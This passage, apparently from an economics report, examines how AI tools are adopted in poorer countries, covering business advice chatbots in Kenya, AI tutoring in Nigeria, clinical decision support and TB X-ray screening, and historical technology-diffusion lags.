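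Mistakes also build up in such a list. A trader with 17 sales per working day makes about 360 a month, so if the program misreads the amount in 1% of them, three or four debts will be wrong each month. Customers will complain about bills that are too high but may keep quiet about those that are too low. An owner who works alone can catch many of these errors by reading each entry before approving it. Skipping ERP is harder for a wholesaler, who also needs software that enforces rules about who may give credit or change a price, which a shared chat does not do by itself.

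The surveys cannot show how well this works, since the last interviews with formal firms date from 2023. A good test would be to give the program to a random half of a group of small traders and check a year later whether the recorded stock matched the goods on the shelf. Researchers would also have to count sales independently, because a trader may photograph only the receipts they are willing to show a tax inspector.

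## Do missing skills limit AI, or does AI make up for them?

A shopkeeper who lets a chatbot keep the books has to notice when it records a debt wrongly. If nobody in the shop can, missing skills limit what AI can do there. But the shopkeeper may want a chatbot because there is no bookkeeper to hire. Some economists argue that new technology spreads fastest where people are well educated, and others that AI helps most where they are not.

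### How schooling speeds up adoption

Nelson and Phelps (1966) made the classic case for schooling in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*. They thought education mattered most in work that keeps changing, because educated managers understand new techniques sooner. Most growth theory at the time treated education as making workers better at a fixed job. Nelson and Phelps pointed to American farming, where better-educated farmers had adopted profitable innovations earlier. These farmers could read about a new idea and judge whether it was promising, while it was sensible for those who could not to wait until educated friends had tried it. Nelson and Phelps accepted that family wealth might explain part of this pattern, since prosperous families could also afford more schooling.

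In their model, T is the level of technology that would be in use if every new technique spread instantly, A is the level actually in use, and h is education:

growth rate of A = Φ(h) × (T − A) / A

Φ(h) is a number that rises with education. The fraction is the distance to the frontier, so a country far behind has more to copy and improves faster for the same amount of schooling. If the frontier grows at a steady rate λ, the country eventually grows at that rate too, but stays behind by a constant gap:

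(T − A) / A = λ / Φ(h)

Suppose the frontier grows by 2% a year, and Φ is 0.04 in a country with good schools and 0.01 in one with poor schools. The gap is then 0.5 in the first country and 2 in the second, so technology in use settles at 67% and 33% of the frontier level. If the frontier grows by 4% a year instead, these levels fall to 50% and 20%. Schooling therefore matters more when technology changes quickly. If technology stopped improving, both countries would eventually catch up fully.

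Nelson and Phelps wrote about managers and farmers within a single economy. Benhabib and Spiegel (1994) adapted their model to countries catching up with one another. They also let education affect a country's ability to develop technology suited to its own production. For example, software that reads handwritten ledgers may depend on local programmers who know what those ledgers look like.

AI could change both λ and Φ. A chatbot that explains new techniques in plain words might double Φ in the country with poor schools, to 0.02, without any change in the schools. If the frontier kept growing by 2% a year, technology in use there would rise from a third to half of the frontier level. But if AI also doubled the frontier's growth rate, the country would stay at a third.

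### Expertise without the experts

The World Bank argues that AI can substitute for scarce skills. Training a physician takes almost a decade, so expanding medical schools produces results slowly. AI can take over some expert tasks much sooner. In some jobs, this could lower the qualifications needed. A junior insurance officer, for instance, might run a branch if software handled risk-related tasks. In other jobs, a single task could move to someone else. A junior farm adviser might use AI to identify pests, which would free the agronomist for other work. These examples come from estimates of what AI could do in each job, not from records of whom employers have hired.

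In experiments, AI has helped less skilled people more. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) reviews several workplace studies. Among 5,172 customer-support agents, an AI assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15% on average and by 30–34% among novices and less skilled agents. In an experiment with 758 management consultants, the weaker half improved by 43% and the stronger half by 17%. But employers had already selected all these people, so they differed from one another much less than workers across a whole country do.

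Cruces and colleagues ran an experiment outside any firm, with 1,174 adults in Argentina in late 2025. Each participant received an email from an imaginary boss, studied several sources of information about a business problem, and wrote a reply with a diagnosis and a solution. A randomly chosen group could use an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

The more educated participants outscored the less educated by 0.55 standard deviations without AI and by 0.14 with it. Less educated participants who used AI scored about 0.7 standard deviations higher than more educated participants who worked without it.

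The task suited AI well because the materials contained everything a participant needed, and it required no knowledge of a particular firm or trade. Argentina is also an upper-middle-income country. Everyone in the less educated group had finished secondary school, and all participants had to use a personal computer, so a sample like this would leave out most workers in Burundi or Mali.

### Which skills are missing?

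Both arguments are about skill in general, but using AI at work can require at least four different skills: reading a language the tool handles well, operating a device, judging the tool's answers, and installing and maintaining systems. AI can make up for some of these much more easily than others.

People need to be able to read to use a tool that answers in text. The World Bank estimated in 2022 that about 70% of ten-year-olds in low- and middle-income countries could not read and understand a simple text. Because the estimate covers only children, and countries as different as Brazil and Niger, it is only a rough guide to future workers in the poorest countries. Speech can replace reading if the model works in the user's language.

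A few languages dominate AI training data, and the World Bank counts weak support for local languages among the main barriers to AI in public services in poorer countries. In 2024, David Adelani and colleagues published IrokoBench, a set of logic, mathematics and general knowledge tests that people had translated into 17 African languages, including Hausa, Swahili and Yoruba. Models did much worse on these tests than on the same questions in English or French. For some large models, translating the questions into English first narrowed the gap, which suggests that the models could often answer the questions but failed to process them in the African languages.

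Models have improved a great deal since then, so the gap is probably smaller now. But a multiple-choice test is easier for a model than understanding a market trader's voice message, which may mix two languages over background noise. The experiments discussed in this section provide little evidence on this problem. For example, one took place in Argentina, where most people speak Spanish, and one in Nigeria was about learning English.

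Figures on digital skills look even worse. The table uses 2023 data from the World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025*. ICT stands for information and communication technology.

| | Low-income | Lower-middle-income | Upper-middle-income | High-income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with basic digital skills | under 5% | 21% | 38% | 66% |
| People with intermediate digital skills | – | under 15% | about 26% | 57% |
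| People with advanced digital skills | under 1% | – | – | about 10% |
| Share of the world's ICT specialists | under 1% | 17% | 29% | 53% |

Only five low-income countries supplied data, and the 5% figure is a poor measure of how many people could use a chatbot. ITU asks people what they have done on a digital device in the past three months. To count as having basic skills overall, a person must have done at least one activity in each of five areas, including creating content, solving problems and staying safe online (ITU, 2025), so someone who only sends messages would not qualify.

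Nearly all internet users have communication skills, whatever their country's income. Most therefore already have the only skill they need to use tools that work through a messaging app such as WhatsApp. Skills in creating content and solving problems are much rarer among people with little schooling, and office workers who use AI to update stock files or prepare accounts are likely to need them.

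The shortage of technical staff is harder to get around. A firm that wants an AI agent to issue invoices needs someone to connect the agent to the firm's records, set its permissions and repair the connection when it breaks. Low-income countries have under 1% of the world's ICT specialists, and some poorer countries lose many of those they train. Three to four times as many skilled digital workers leave Nigeria and Bangladesh as arrive, according to LinkedIn data. A survey of African universities found that 40% had not updated their ICT courses in more than five years.

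AI can now write much of the software such a firm would need, which should reduce setup costs. The evidence on who benefits is mixed. Cruces and colleagues summarise three field experiments with 4,867 developers, in which an AI coding assistant helped less experienced developers more. A later study of over 160,000 developers found gains mainly among experienced ones. If the later finding is closer to the truth, a country with few senior engineers will benefit less from coding tools. In either case, the firm still needs people who can provide on-site support, such as when the warehouse scanner stops working.

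### AI advice for Kenyan business owners

No survey measures how well people judge an AI model's answers, but an experiment in Kenya shows why that judgement matters. For *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) recruited 640 small business owners through Facebook advertisements. They gave a random group unlimited access to a WhatsApp adviser built on GPT-4, which they had instructed to take Kenyan conditions into account and to answer each question with three to five practical suggestions. The other owners received a standard business guide, so that the comparison would separate the effect of AI from the effect of getting any help.

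The owners were not typical of Kenyan traders. The median owner was 26, had run the business for a year and held a college degree. Most made between about $15 and $340 a month in profit. They ran a wide range of businesses, including poultry farms, fast-food shops and internet cafés.

Otis and colleagues surveyed the owners four times over the next two months. On average, the adviser had no clear effect on revenue and profit. The estimate was 0.05 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.16. This interval is consistent with a small benefit but rules out one as large as the roughly 0.5 standard deviations that earlier studies found for writing and customer support.

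The average combines opposite results for weaker and stronger businesses, a comparison the researchers had planned in advance. The adviser reduced revenue or profit by almost 10% for owners whose businesses had been doing worse than the median before the experiment, and raised it by about 15% for those who had been doing better. The evidence for the loss is stronger than for the gain, since the confidence interval for the gain runs from slightly below zero to 0.38 standard deviations. The difference between the two groups is statistically significant.

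In the published version of *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis and colleagues find that weaker and stronger owners asked similar questions and received similar advice, but acted on different parts of it. They had first thought that the weaker owners asked for help with harder problems, but later dropped this explanation. Their article in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, reports that everyone received some generic suggestions, such as lowering prices or spending more on advertising, and that the weaker owners were more likely to follow them. Stronger owners chose ideas that fitted their business. For example, one car-wash owner began selling cold sodas to waiting customers, and the owner of an internet café rented out gaming accessories.

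A price cut can harm a small shop. If a trader buys soap for 80 shillings a bar and sells it for 100, a 10% price cut halves the profit on each bar from 20 shillings to 10, so the trader has to sell twice as many bars to earn the same profit. Few small shops can double their sales by cutting prices, especially if the shop next door cuts its prices too.

This fits Nelson and Phelps's account, in which farmers who could not tell good ideas from bad waited to see how a new technique worked for others. The adviser may have encouraged some Kenyan owners to act without waiting. But schooling is unlikely to explain the whole split, because at least half of the owners had a college degree. The experiment also did not randomise judgement, and stronger owners may have had more cash or better locations for trying promising ideas. Two months is also a short time for advertising to pay off.

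The adviser used a model from 2023, and a current one might give fewer generic answers. *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* (Anderson, 2026) registers a similar randomised trial in Kampala of an adviser designed to help owners understand their customers and increase demand. If the trial tracks which advice each owner follows, it could show whether better models have made the owner's judgement less important.

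### A tutor with teachers in the room

Results from a Nigerian school programme are more encouraging, but the students had much more support than the Kenyan owners. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) evaluates after-school English lessons held in Benin City in June and July 2024. Students aged about 15, from nine public schools, could attend twelve 90-minute sessions in a computer lab. They worked in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, a free chatbot that ran on GPT-4.

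Teachers had received three days of training. They began each session with a prepared prompt designed to make the chatbot help students reason instead of giving them the answer. They then walked around the room to keep the conversations on topic. They also warned students that the chatbot could invent facts. Separate monitors recorded attendance and problems such as power cuts, which were common.

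De Simone and colleagues chose participants by lottery from student volunteers. After six weeks, students who had won a place scored 0.24 standard deviations higher in English than those who had not. They also scored 0.21 standard deviations higher on the school's end-of-year English exam, which covered much more than the sessions had. Students at every level improved, but those with better earlier marks or from better-off families gained more. Some of the poorest students had rarely or never used a computer before.

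The trial does not show how much of the gain came from AI, because the students who used it also got up to 18 extra hours of English practice under a teacher's supervision, while the comparison group had only their normal classes. A third group that spent the same extra hours with a teacher and a textbook would have helped separate the effect of AI from the effect of more practice.

Many students also missed the final test. Of those who had won a place, 64% took it, compared with 50% of the rest. Students who kept attending may have been more motivated, but the gain remains positive in a cautious calculation that allows for uneven dropout. Excluding one large school cuts the effect on the overall test, which included questions on AI and digital skills, from 0.31 to 0.16 standard deviations and makes it much less certain.

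De Simone and colleagues equate the gains with 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling, but this may reflect how little students learn in an ordinary year as much as the size of the gains. They also project gains of 1.2 to 2.2 standard deviations from a full year of sessions. This assumes that each session helps as much as the last, which a six-week trial cannot test.

A trial in Ghana, which De Simone and colleagues cite, used less supervision. Students had a phone for one hour a week to study mathematics on their own with an AI tutor, and their scores rose by 0.36 standard deviations more than those of students without it. But a Turkish study found that an AI tool could harm learning if students relied on it too heavily. Prompts designed to prevent this gave better results.

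Evidence on teachers as users is more limited. *Teacher Professional Development on WhatsApp and LLMs* (Cannanure, 2026) describes a training course that a chatbot delivered over WhatsApp to 14 teachers in Cameroon, a lower-middle-income country. Some used it heavily, including three primary teachers who sent 238, 173 and 85 messages. This shows that teachers who already use WhatsApp every day can manage such a course, but not that they taught better afterwards. A start-up that one of the researchers advises helped to run the course.

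### Who can check the answer?

The Argentine and Kenyan experiments tested different kinds of work, which may explain why their results seem to contradict each other. The Argentine participants had to explain a problem using information in front of them, and a good written answer completed the task. The Kenyan owners had to choose which advice to follow, spend money carrying it out and wait for customers to respond. Clear writing can make a chatbot's email useful immediately, but it doesn't ensure that a plan for a car wash will work.

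The cost of checking also affects whether automation pays. In the earlier tax return example, software that saved an accountant two hours per return broke even at about 107 returns a year. If the accountant has to spend 20 minutes checking each return, the break-even volume rises to about 130, and if the check takes an hour and 50 minutes, the volume rises to 6,000. A clerk at $1.20 an hour could do a 20-minute check for $0.40, but only if the check is simple, such as comparing the totals with the receipts.

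Standard tasks are easier to check because many people have done them before and agree on what a correct result looks like. A customer-support agent can follow a suggested answer to a common billing question and find out within minutes whether it worked. A farmer who follows poor advice about seed may not see the result until the harvest, and may then blame the rain for a bad crop. Clinicians who use AI have the same difficulty checking a diagnosis, and a wrong one can be fatal.

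When work is less standardized, the same advice can help one user and harm another. Suppose a chatbot gives a shop owner five suggestions. Two would each raise monthly profit by $20, and the other three, which are generic, would each lower it by $10. An owner who follows only the two good suggestions gains $40 a month, while one who follows only the three generic ones loses $30. Making the advice cheaper or more widely available would not change this.

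A better chatbot could replace the judgement that owners now have to supply. If it left out the three bad ideas, both owners would gain $40. To do that, it would have to know each shop's costs, prices and customers. The researchers in Kenya suggest giving AI tools more of this information, such as a firm's financial data. But as the evidence on business software showed, many small firms in poor countries do not have it in digital form, and some do not have it at all. The owners who most need help with choosing may therefore be the least able to give a chatbot the information it needs.

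## Why is the same clinical task automated in some health systems and not in others?

Clinicians, like shop owners, have to judge the advice an AI system gives them, even when the system diagnoses better than they do. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a study, published in *Science* that October, of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents act as a panel of doctors. The system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests before naming a disease. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

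Park (2026), in the South Korean outlet iNews24, points out that hospitals usually give the hardest cases to specialists or teams, who were not part of the comparison. Test results in the simulation are also available as soon as someone requests them. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the study did not establish whether real patients would do better, but Microsoft is working with a Boston hospital to find out.

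The AI capability itself is easy to transfer between health systems. Sizov (2026) reports in the Ukrainian outlet InternetUA that much of the system's accuracy came from the underlying models, and that OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 gave the best results. A clinic in Bujumbura with an internet connection could also use models like these, and might need them more than a Boston hospital does. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD, according to Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*.

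### What a clinic has to supply

Suppose a nurse in a rural clinic wants to use software to check the eyes of a woman with diabetes. The nurse needs a camera and a photograph sharp enough for the software to read. To see whether any eye damage is getting worse, the nurse also needs the woman's earlier results, which may be in a paper file at another clinic. If the check adds five minutes to each visit and the clinic sees 60 people a day, it takes five hours of staff time a day.

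Using the software on a real patient requires things that Microsoft's simulated patients did not. If it finds damage, the woman needs a specialist who can treat it and the bus fare to get there. The health ministry or another regulator must have allowed the software, and someone has to be responsible if it misses the disease.

### Eye screening in Thailand

*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020), an early field study in Thailand, shows how much these conditions matter. The software screened for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness if it isn't treated early. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and made a first assessment, then sent the images to an ophthalmologist. The study found that nurses varied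 in how well they could judge the images.

Beede and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics that used Google's software. In the first six months, the software rejected 21% of 1,838 images as too poor to grade. Pupils open wider in dim light, which lets the camera capture more of the eye, but only two of the clinics had a screening room that staff could darken.

Patients with a rejected image were referred to a specialist, even if the nurse saw no sign of disease. If each patient had one photograph per eye and rejections were unrelated, a 21% rejection rate would mean that 38% of patients had at least one image rejected. The true share would be lower, since dark pupils and a bright room affected both photographs and probably caused both to fail in many cases, but many patients would still make unnecessary journeys.

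The software ran on remote computers, so each image had to go over the clinic's internet connection. An upload that took a few seconds in the laboratory could take 60 to 90 seconds in a clinic. At one clinic, a two-hour outage cut the number of patients screened that day from 200 to 100.

A larger deployment went better. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues, in *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, followed 7,651 patients in Thailand's national screening programme between December 2018 and March 2020. The software was 94.7% accurate at identifying sight-threatening disease. Nearly a third of patients still needed a referral, including those with unusable images or poor vision. Patients got their results on the spot, but retina specialists also checked every image as a precaution, so they had as many to read as before.

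### A safety net for clinicians in Nairobi

Penda Health, a network of 16 low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi, uses AI to check its clinicians' work. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, runs inside the electronic patient record. Whenever the clinician finishes a field, such as the diagnosis, OpenAI's GPT-4o reviews the notes so far. A green tick means no concern and a yellow bell offers advice. A red alert opens a window that the clinician has to acknowledge, but they can still ignore the advice.

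*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers nearly 40,000 visits to 15 of the clinics between January and April 2025. Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. Physicians who did not know which clinicians had it then rated the records of 5,666 visits. The table shows how much less often clinicians with AI Consult made errors, first in a month when they were getting used to it and then in the seven weeks after Penda began actively promoting it.

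| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction in the next seven weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Choosing tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

In the first month, the reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were too small to distinguish from zero. At the start, 35–40% of visits ended with at least one red alert unresolved, about the same share as in the comparison group, where the software recorded alerts but did not show them to clinicians.

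Penda then appointed respected clinicians to promote the tool, coached clinicians individually and told them how they ranked against their colleagues. Some had been writing up visits after the patient had gone to collect medicine, when it was too late to change the prescription, so Penda coached them to write during the visit. The share of visits with unresolved red alerts fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the other group.

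Korom and colleagues credit this active deployment for much of the improvement. But Penda's engineers also spent the first month adjusting the alerts and fixing a delay, which brought the average response time below three seconds. The study cannot separate the effect of coaching from that of faster software.

Penda was also unusually well prepared. It had used electronic records since 2017 and an earlier system of automatic reminders since 2019. Its first version of AI Consult required clinicians to click a button for advice, which they did in only about 60% of visits. A clinic that still uses paper would need to go through several of these stages before copying the current version.

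OpenAI paid for the study, and several of its employees helped write it. Physicians who rated the same record often disagreed about whether it contained an error. They also judged care from what clinicians had written, and the AI group wrote longer notes, so some of the apparent improvement in care could be an improvement in note-taking.

### Better notes, but healthier patients?

The 2026 trial by Agweyu and colleagues measured AI Consult's effect on patients' health. It covered all 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025, with 103 clinical officers randomly assigned to work with or without the tool. An expert panel judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the comparison group.

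After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate favours AI, with five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. The plausible range runs from 13 fewer to one more, so the trial did not find a clear benefit. The estimate probably changed direction because the two groups had different mixes of clinics. The Zimmerman clinic alone supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group but only 9% of those in the other group.

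Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician does, which leaves little room to improve outcomes. Agweyu and colleagues report that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on deaths and hospital stays. Individual patients may still benefit a great deal. In a Michigan Public story (2026), a Penda clinician said she would have sent a child home if the tool had not prompted her to look again. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis, and the child may need surgery.

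As in the earlier study, reviewers preferred the AI group's notes, diagnoses and treatment plans. They also rated 92% of 1,000 red alerts as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of these cases and partly in another 57%. Penda offered no extra incentives to use the tool during this trial, and greater use might have produced a larger effect.

Evidence from Nigeria suggests a different explanation, that even good notes may not show what the clinician missed. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), health workers at two private clinics in Kano examined 660 patients, wrote a care plan for each, and revised it after reading feedback from a language model. A physician then examined each patient independently and compared the two plans without knowing which one had been revised.

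The health workers liked the feedback and changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. University physicians who read only the notes preferred the revised plans, as the reviewers in Nairobi had, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. Laboratory tests also showed little or no improvement. With AI, health workers ordered fewer unnecessary malaria tests but more unnecessary tests for anaemia and urinary infections, and they detected no more cases of any of the three.

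The model made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient, and the health workers followed about a third of them. The workers were only slightly better than chance at picking those that brought their plan closer to the physician's. When Abaluck and colleagues gave the model the symptoms that the physician had recorded, its advice improved, but not nearly enough to match the physician's plan, so incomplete examinations explain only part of the problem.

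The Kano experiment used a prototype in two clinics, and the health workers said they would normally have referred 77% of the patients to a physician. The experiment may therefore understate how much AI can help with simpler cases. But it is a good reason to doubt any study that measures the quality of care only from written records.

Neither Kenya nor Nigeria is a low-income country. The clinics in both countries also had electronic records, laboratories and physicians available for advice, which a public clinic in Burundi may not have.

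### Where software can replace the reader

Tuberculosis (TB) screening is the clearest case of a clinical task that is easier to automate in a poor country than in a rich one. TB killed 1.1 million people in 2025, and 30 countries had 88% of the new cases, according to World Health Organization figures reported by the Chinese news agency Xinhua (Wang, 2026). Chest X-rays can find people who may have the disease, but many places have nobody trained to read them.

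Since 2021, World Health Organization (WHO) recommendations have allowed software to read chest X-rays ["in place of human readers"](WHO) when health workers screen people aged 15 and over.

The software scores each X-ray, and anyone whose score is above a chosen threshold has a laboratory test. Staff still take the X-ray and confirm the disease before treatment starts, so the software replaces only the person who reads the image.

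WHO's *3.2.1 Summary of the evidence and rationale* explains how its experts reached this decision. They used three independent evaluations of three products, each set to detect 90% of people with TB, to compare how many false alarms the products and human readers produced. Results for both products and readers varied widely between places, but the ranges overlapped so much that the experts saw little difference in accuracy. The readers in these evaluations were probably more skilled than the general practitioners who read X-rays in many ordinary clinics.

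WHO rated the certainty of this evidence as low and made its recommendation conditional. It has kept the recommendation since, and in 2025 it approved six products, according to EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025).

The choice of threshold depends on how many laboratory tests a programme can afford. The table uses invented accuracy figures for a programme that screens 10,000 people, 100 of whom have TB.

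| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people with TB that the software flags | 90% | 80% |
| Share of healthy people that it clears | 60% | 80% |
| People with TB found | 90 | 80 |
| Healthy people sent for a test | 3,960 | 1,980 |
| Tests per person found | 45 | 26 |

At $10 a test, the low threshold finds ten more people with TB for an extra $19,900. A programme with too few tests might have to choose the high threshold and miss those ten people. The right threshold also varies between groups. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* (Nguyen, Le-Quy and colleagues, 2026) notes, for example, that scars from earlier TB can trigger false alarms. It also finds little evidence so far on whether the software improves survival or cure.

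The same program would be much less useful in the United States, where about 3 people in 100,000 develop TB each year. With the low threshold, screening a million people would find about 27 cases and send 400,000 healthy people for tests. American hospitals mostly take chest X-rays for other reasons, and a radiologist checks the same image for cancer, pneumonia and heart failure. TB software cannot replace that reading because it detects only TB.

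Legal rules also differ. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has mostly cleared chest X-ray software to help radiologists or to move urgent images up the queue. A radiologist still signs the report and can be sued over a missed tumour. In a TB programme with no radiologist, X-rays may go unread without software, so the software's mistakes are easier to accept.

### Who answers for a mistake?

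Rich countries let software make some clinical decisions alone. In 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a program that screens for diabetic retinopathy without a clinician interpreting the image. Its maker accepted liability for wrong results when clinics use it as directed. According to the technology site Fudzilla, Google's eye-screening software was still waiting for FDA approval in 2020 but had European clearance that covered Thailand, so clinics could use it there but not in the United States.

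IDx-DR and the TB programs each screen for one disease, and a patient with a positive result sees a specialist or has another test. This makes them easier to regulate than a system like MAI-DxO, which could suggest any disease and any treatment. A regulator can measure how often a program misses TB, but would need evidence on thousands of conditions to do the same for a general diagnostic system.

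Penda avoided much of this difficulty by leaving every decision to the clinician. Its study still needed approval from an ethics committee, a research licence, and the consent of the health ministry, the digital health agency and Nairobi County. Leaving decisions to clinicians also limits how much labour the tool can save, since the clinician responsible for the decision still has to see the patient.

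From 9 December 2026, European Union countries must apply new liability rules that treat software as a product, so patients harmed by a defective program can claim compensation from its maker without proving negligence. This may make hospitals more willing to rely on software, but developers less willing to sell it for unsupervised use.

A WHO recommendation gives a health ministry a reason to allow TB software, and WHO also assesses individual products, which helps countries whose own regulators have few staff. But the recommendation does not settle liability in any country, so a patient whose TB the software missed may still have no clear person or company to hold responsible. Where courts are slow and few patients sue, unclear liability may not delay adoption much, but it leaves patients with less protection.

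### Why dressing a wound stays manual

The Atlas's model rated wound care as not automatable in either Greece or Somalia. The main obstacle is technical rather than legal or organisational. A nurse has to lift an old dressing without tearing new skin, clean around the wound, and notice whether it smells infected or has become deeper. Patients may flinch, and wounds differ in shape. Software can measure a wound from a photograph, but no robot on the market can do the rest reliably in an ordinary clinic.

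If such a robot existed, the two countries might no longer have the same rating. Suppose it cost $20,000 a year and dressed 2,500 wounds in that time, at $8 per dressing. A nurse who takes 20 minutes per dressing costs $10 at $30 an hour and $1 at $3 an hour. The robot would save money only in the country with the higher wage, for the same reason as the billing software in the earlier example.

### When the grant ends

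Outside funders often pay for a new tool's first use in clinics. The Gates Foundation and the World Bank, for example, paid for the Kano experiment. A grant can cover both the software and the engineers, training and repairs that make it work. The Atlas's scores exclude projects that depend on such support.

At Penda, the AI model itself costs about $0.04 per patient, or $16,000 a year for the network's 400,000 visits. Spending on antibiotics was about $0.15 per patient lower in the AI group. But that saving goes to patients or their insurers, who pay for the medicine, and a clinic that sells it could lose income.

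Electronic records, technical support and coaching cost more than the model itself. If they cost Penda $80,000 a year, that is $0.20 per visit. A single public clinic with 10,000 visits a year might manage with a quarter of that budget, but it would still pay $2 per visit, or 50 times the cost of the model.

TB programmes face similar costs. Developers may charge for each image or each machine, and programmes also have to maintain the X-ray equipment, update the software and train staff. Nguyen and colleagues cite a Nigerian study in which screening with portable X-ray machines and software cost less per case found than asking people about symptoms, because many people with TB had no symptoms. That result depends on how common TB is where the machines are used.

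Donors have become more selective. The Global Fund's *Quarterly tuberculosis update* (2026) gives lower priority to mass X-ray camps for the general population and favours screening people at high risk. WHO's *Amid challenges, countries increase domestic investment to protect progress against tuberculosis* (2026) reports that international funding for TB is falling, though some countries are spending more of their own money. A ministry that takes over a donated machine has to decide whether maintaining the machine is worth more than the laboratory tests or drugs the same money would buy.

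### Technical, organisational and legal limits

One way to classify the limits on clinical AI is by what would remove them. A better machine would remove a technical limit, a change in how a clinic works would remove an organisational one, and a new rule would remove a legal one.

| Obstacle | Kind of limit | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| No robot can dress a wound reliably | Technical | A new kind of machine |
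| Eye photographs are too dark to read | Technical and organisational | Software that tolerates poor images, or a dark room |
| The clinician misses a symptom | Mostly organisational | More time and training for examinations |
| Clinicians ignore good alerts | Organisational | Coaching and faster responses |
| No specialist can treat the patient | Organisational | More specialists, or transport to them |
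| A radiologist must sign the report | Legal | A rule that accepts software's reading |
| Nobody is clearly liable for an error | Legal | A law or contract that assigns liability |

Technical limits vary least between countries. Organisational limits probably explain most of the difference between rich and poor health systems in the cases above. Some of these limits, such as a room with too much light, are cheap to fix, but a shortage of specialists can take decades to fix.

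Legal limits on automation can be looser in health systems with fewer radiologists. A system with many radiologists has good reason to require one to sign each report, while one with almost none may allow software to read X-rays alone. But that permission is of little use if the clinic has no laboratory test to confirm the result.

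## How long did such gaps last for earlier technologies?

Some technologies have reached poor countries within a few years of their invention. Economists who study how technologies spread distinguish the adoption lag, which is the time between a technology's invention and its first use in a country, from intensity of use, which is how widely the country uses the technology once it has arrived. Over the past two centuries, poor countries have nearly caught up with rich ones in adoption lag but have fallen further behind in intensity of use.

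### A short lag and a long gap

Suppose a developer releases a billing program in 2000, and firms in two countries start using it a few years later. The table gives invented figures for 2025, with every firm sending the same number of invoices.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| First use | 2002 | 2005 |
| Adoption lag | 2 years | 5 years |
| Firms that have the program | 80% | 20% |
| Share of those firms' invoices that go through it | 75% | 30% |
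| Share of all invoices that go through it | 60% | 6% |

Country B started only three years after country A, but it uses the program for a tenth as large a share of its invoices. A third measure, the usage lag, is the number of years since the leader used the technology as much as the follower does now. If country A passed country B's current share of 6% in 2004, the usage lag is 21 years. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) reports that Vietnam had as many personal computers per person in 1994 as the United States had in 1980, a usage lag of 14 years.

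Early research counted only adopters. In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches tracked the share of American corn land planted with hybrid seed, which followed an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. Few countries kept such records for other technologies, but many recorded totals, such as tonnes of shipping or the number of telephones. Totals measure overall use, but they don't separate the number of users from how much each one uses the technology. For country B, they would give the 6% without showing whether few firms had the program or many firms had it but rarely opened it.

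### Reading a start date from a curve

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, used totals of this kind to estimate when 15 technologies reached 166 countries. The technologies range from steamships and railways to personal computers and MRI scanners. Statistics often begin long after a technology arrives, so the method infers the start date from the shape of the usage curve. Leaving out a term for labour costs, the equation is

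log of use = level + log of national income + trend × year + b × log(years since adoption)

The last term makes the curve bend because the logarithm of the years since adoption rises by less each year. It rises by 0.69 between the first year and the second, by 0.10 between the tenth and the eleventh, and by only 0.02 between the fiftieth and the fifty-first. If a country's use is growing fast but that growth is slowing sharply, the country must have adopted the technology recently. The level term moves the whole curve up or down without changing its bend, so economists can tell low intensity of use from a late start.

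The 2008 working-paper version by Comin and Hobijn applies this to steam and motor ships, whose invention it dates to an American patent of 1788. It estimates that the United States adopted them in 1813, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959, 171 years after the patent. These dates are the starting points that best fit each country's curve, not records of the first ship to arrive.

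Comin and Hobijn find an average adoption lag of 45 years in their published paper (47 in the working paper). The lag has shrunk steadily, by about 4.3 years for each decade later that a technology was invented. Steamships and railways took around a century to reach half of the countries, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years. Sub-Saharan African countries adopted the telegraph 30 years later than the average country and the telephone 10 years later, but the most recent technologies only one or two years later. Comin and Hobijn estimate that differences in adoption lags account for at least a quarter of the differences in income per person between countries.

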